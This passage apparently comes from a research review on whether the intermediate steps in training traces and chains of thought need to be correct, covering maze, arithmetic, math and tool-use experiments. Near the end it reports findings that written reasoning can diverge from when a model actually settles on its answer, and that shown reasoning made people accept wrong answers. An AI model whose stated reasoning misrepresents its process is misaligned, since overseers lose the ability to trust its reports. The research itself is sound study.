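| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Random walls, correct | Random walls, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
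| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

Models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did better than models trained on correct traces in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest gap on familiar mazes was 33 points, on random walls, and it shrank to 22 when the researchers repeated the training from different starting parameters.

Part of that gap may arise because proper A* traces are hard to write. In the random-wall models, 31.1 percent of traces were malformed after training on correct traces, compared with 4.5 percent after training on swapped ones. Models trained on correct traces also often ran out of space before giving a path. A swapped trace doesn't have to match the maze, so it may be easier to finish.

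The researchers then used GRPO to train the models further on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding only the path. The next table shows the results on the kind of maze used in training.

| Training mazes and traces | Correct paths, before | Correct paths, after | Valid traces, before | Valid traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 99.5 | 0 | 0 |
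| Random walls, correct | 56.2 | 89.1 | 81.1 | 43.4 |
| Random walls, swapped | 89.1 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every model's paths but did not reliably improve the traces. In the random-wall model trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell by almost half. Paths also improved on unfamiliar mazes. On depth-first mazes, the Wilson model trained on swapped traces improved from 52.6 to 81.9 percent, while the one trained on correct traces improved from 54.0 to 62.4 percent.

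Models trained on a mix of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on only one kind. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, they scored 64.7 percent when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8 percent when half were, and 60.0 percent when three-quarters were. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the traces matters more than their meaning. Another reading is that a model can learn to ignore traces that are always irrelevant, but not traces that are sometimes useful.

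### The case against meaningful steps

Training on intermediate text clearly raises accuracy, but the gain persists even when the text has nothing to do with the problem. From these and related experiments, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position* that the gain can't depend on the text being a correct derivation. They argue that if accuracy is the goal, the steps don't need to be meaningful, and that requiring them to be could even hurt by ruling out text that would work better.

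They suggest that intermediate text acts as a learned addition to the prompt. For a given question, some string of words may make the right answer more likely, even if it makes no sense to a person. They compare this to the meaningless strings that attackers add to prompts to get around a model's safety training. They also note that DeepSeek's model became less accurate when the company retrained it to write its reasoning in readable English instead of a mix of English and Chinese.

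If this is true in general, execution traces lose their main advantage. The interpreter would still guarantee correct steps, but their correctness would not make the model more accurate.

The maze results show that a model can benefit from traces that aren't valid derivations, but they don't explain why unrelated traces raised accuracy from 10 to 83 percent. The traces may have taught the models how cells and distances on a grid are related, which is the same in every maze. Writing a long text before the path also gives a model more computation, even if the text is wrong.

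### Problems that need their steps

Mazes are an unusual test because the answer itself contains steps. A path lists one position or move after another, so a model can work out each from the one before, with or without a search record. The answer to `best_run` is a single number, so a model that skips the running totals has to do all the work at once, and it may not have enough layers to do that for a long list.

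Puduppully and colleagues ran the swapping experiment on problems closer to this case. Their synthetic word problems define quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of organs in each manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh, so the solver must calculate each quantity after the ones it depends on. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. The arithmetic is modulo 23, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15 percent of the time.

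| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10 percent shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30 percent shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The overall score of 81.7 percent understates the harm from swapped traces because most of the problems it covers are short. The model trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30 percent of those with eleven, and 20 percent of those with fifteen. On longer problems, it did little better than always answering 0. Matching each problem with a trace of the same length made no real difference.

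This is the best available evidence that steps must relate to the problem when the calculation is long. A model may be able to solve a short problem within its layers, even while writing irrelevant text. The pattern also agrees with the learnability theorems, in which the advantage of seeing the steps often grows with the number of steps.

The shuffled traces show that the steps don't have to be perfect. With 10 percent shuffling, the model matched the one trained on correct traces even on the longest problems, although none of its own traces passed the checker. Evidently, enough of the calculation remained intact to be useful. With 30 percent shuffling, accuracy on the longest problems fell by half.

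### Pretrained models

Models trained from scratch on one puzzle may also learn differently from models already trained on much of the internet. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated their maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written as English sentences.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
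| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| No traces | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The important comparisons differed from those in the earlier results, although the researchers describe the two sets of results as largely consistent. Swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of the five kinds of maze. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five, by almost 23 points on depth-first mazes. On the three kinds without loops, every correct answer from the model trained on correct traces also had a valid trace. A model trained on paths alone reached 99.7 percent on Wilson mazes, which also confirms that a model can solve these mazes without a search record.

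Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), a different team from CodeI/O's, used a much larger model and ordinary math problems in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains of thought from another model, then repeated the training with the chains damaged in various ways. The table shows the average score on four math benchmarks.

| Training chains | Average score |
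|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Unchanged | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 50 percent of digits randomized | 64.2 |
| 70 percent of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that the structure of a chain matters far more than its content. Many wrong numbers in the training chains did little harm, but the model gained nothing from chains with steps in the wrong order. Some of the smaller differences are uncertain because two of the four benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

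The jump between 70 and 100 percent probably occurs because the right digit remains the most common one until every digit is random. When 70 percent of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears about 37 percent of the time, because some replacements happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7 percent of the time, so a model that learns these frequencies will still favor the right digit. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the model can't learn which is right. Unlike consistent errors, random errors can therefore partly cancel out over many examples.

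The model could also do arithmetic before this training, when it scored 84.8 percent on MATH500. A few thousand chains probably taught it to reason at length and check its work, and wrong digits don't interfere much with learning to do this.

The experiment in the last row of the table is the most similar to the one with swapped mazes, but it had the opposite result. Training on steps from other problems left the model 12 points worse than no training, even though each example still ended with a correct write-up. The experiment also weakens the distinction between structure and content, since a step about geometry in a counting problem is wrong in both respects. Structure and content are even harder to separate in an execution trace. If a trace of `best_run` gives the running total as 5 after the third number and then adds 2 to get 6, the wrong value also breaks the link between the steps.

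Training on flawed chains does more harm when the model can't already do the task. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on chains from a stronger model. On MATH, chains with wrong final answers improved the models more than correct solutions written by people. The researchers think this is because the chains were closer to the models' own way of writing and still contained many valid steps. But the models could hardly solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target, before training. Chains that missed the target raised their accuracy to between 16 and 21 percent, compared with 34 to 38 percent for chains that reached it.

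In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models on question-answering data in which every final answer was correct and only the steps varied. One step classified the question, and the other picked out the relevant facts from a passage. Training on correct steps beat training on incorrect ones in four of seven comparisons, but it clearly beat training with no steps in only one. In that comparison, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.3 percent with correct steps, 20.3 with incorrect steps and 3.4 with none. Where steps don't improve accuracy, the experiment can't show whether their correctness matters.

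A study of tool use found a more striking result, though it bears on the question only indirectly. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) trained models on recorded tool calls that had run successfully, with reasoning that another model had added afterward. When training included that reasoning, a 9-billion-parameter model gave a final answer to only 17.5 percent of tasks. It gave one to 86.0 percent when the researchers excluded the reasoning from the training objective but kept the tool calls and answers.

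These percentages count any final answer, right or wrong. The model trained on the reasoning also made more tool calls, so it may often have used up its limit of eight turns. Nobody showed that the added reasoning was false, but the experiment suggests that explanations accompanying correct actions can still be poor training text, which is a risk for narrated traces too.

### Accuracy and trust

People also read a model's steps to decide whether to believe its answer, and steps that raise accuracy may not help them decide. Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate different kinds of reasoning text. Training on long chains from DeepSeek's R1 model gave most models their best accuracy, but readers rated these chains lowest for clarity and faithfulness, at about 3.4 out of 5. They rated the short, correct traces at about 4.8, although training on those gave the worst accuracy.

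Readable steps can also mislead people. Kambhampati and colleagues describe another experiment from their group in which people saw answers they could not check themselves. People were more likely to accept wrong answers when they were also shown the reasoning or a summary of it.

The written steps may not show when the model settles on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used models' internal activity to estimate when they settled on an answer, and compared that with when the answer appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average. Agreement tended to be lower where the chain of thought improved accuracy most.

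The models may still do useful reasoning despite these results. As Puduppully and colleagues point out, a model can produce an invalid trace while calculating soundly inside. But developers who want steps people can rely on have to check the steps separately, even if wrong steps would give the same accuracy.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trains models on narrated program traces with altered or swapped values while keeping everything else the same. The closest studies vary something else. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) compares training on traces with training on the same 3,208 C files without traces, which tests whether traces help but not whether they have to be correct. Nye and colleagues used faulty programs, but the traces of those programs were accurate.

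The experiment would start with a large set of checked narrations. A program would then change the numbers in each one and leave the wording, length, question and final answer alone. For `best_run` and the list [3, -5, 4, 2], the versions could be:

| Version | Running total | Best so far | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3, 0, 4, 6 | 3, 3, 4, 6 | 6 |
| One wrong value | 3, 0, 5, 6 | 3, 3, 4, 6 | 6 |
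| Error carried forward | 3, 0, 5, 7 | 3, 3, 5, 7 | 6 |
| Wrong rule, total never resets | 3, -2, 2, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 6 |
| Values from the list [2, -3, 1, 4] | 2, 0, 1, 5 | 2, 2, 2, 5 | 6 |
| No steps | - | - | 6 |

Including several kinds of error would be important, because random slips may cancel out, as the digits probably did, while a wrong rule gives the model a consistent but mistaken procedure to learn. Chandra and colleagues cite work by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but are harmed by even a few errors that spoil every later step. Some of the narration would also need small changes, since a sentence about resetting the total makes no sense if the total never resets.

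The tests should include long lists, because a model may handle four numbers without steps. If correct values matter for executing code, the gap between the versions should widen as the lists get longer. Tests such as BBH and GPQA would show whether correct values also matter for general reasoning. If all the versions with steps raised those scores equally, the gains would have to come from the style of the narration, the choice of problems or the extra training, and not from the correctness of the values. Each version would need several training runs, since many of the gains reported for narrated traces are only a few points.

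A further test could show whether the trained model uses its steps. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a method for CRUXEval in which researchers change a variable in a model's own correct trace and let the model continue from there. In the example, they would change the running total after the third number from 4 to 5. The model should then answer 7 if it calculates from its written steps, or still answer 6 if it works from the original list.
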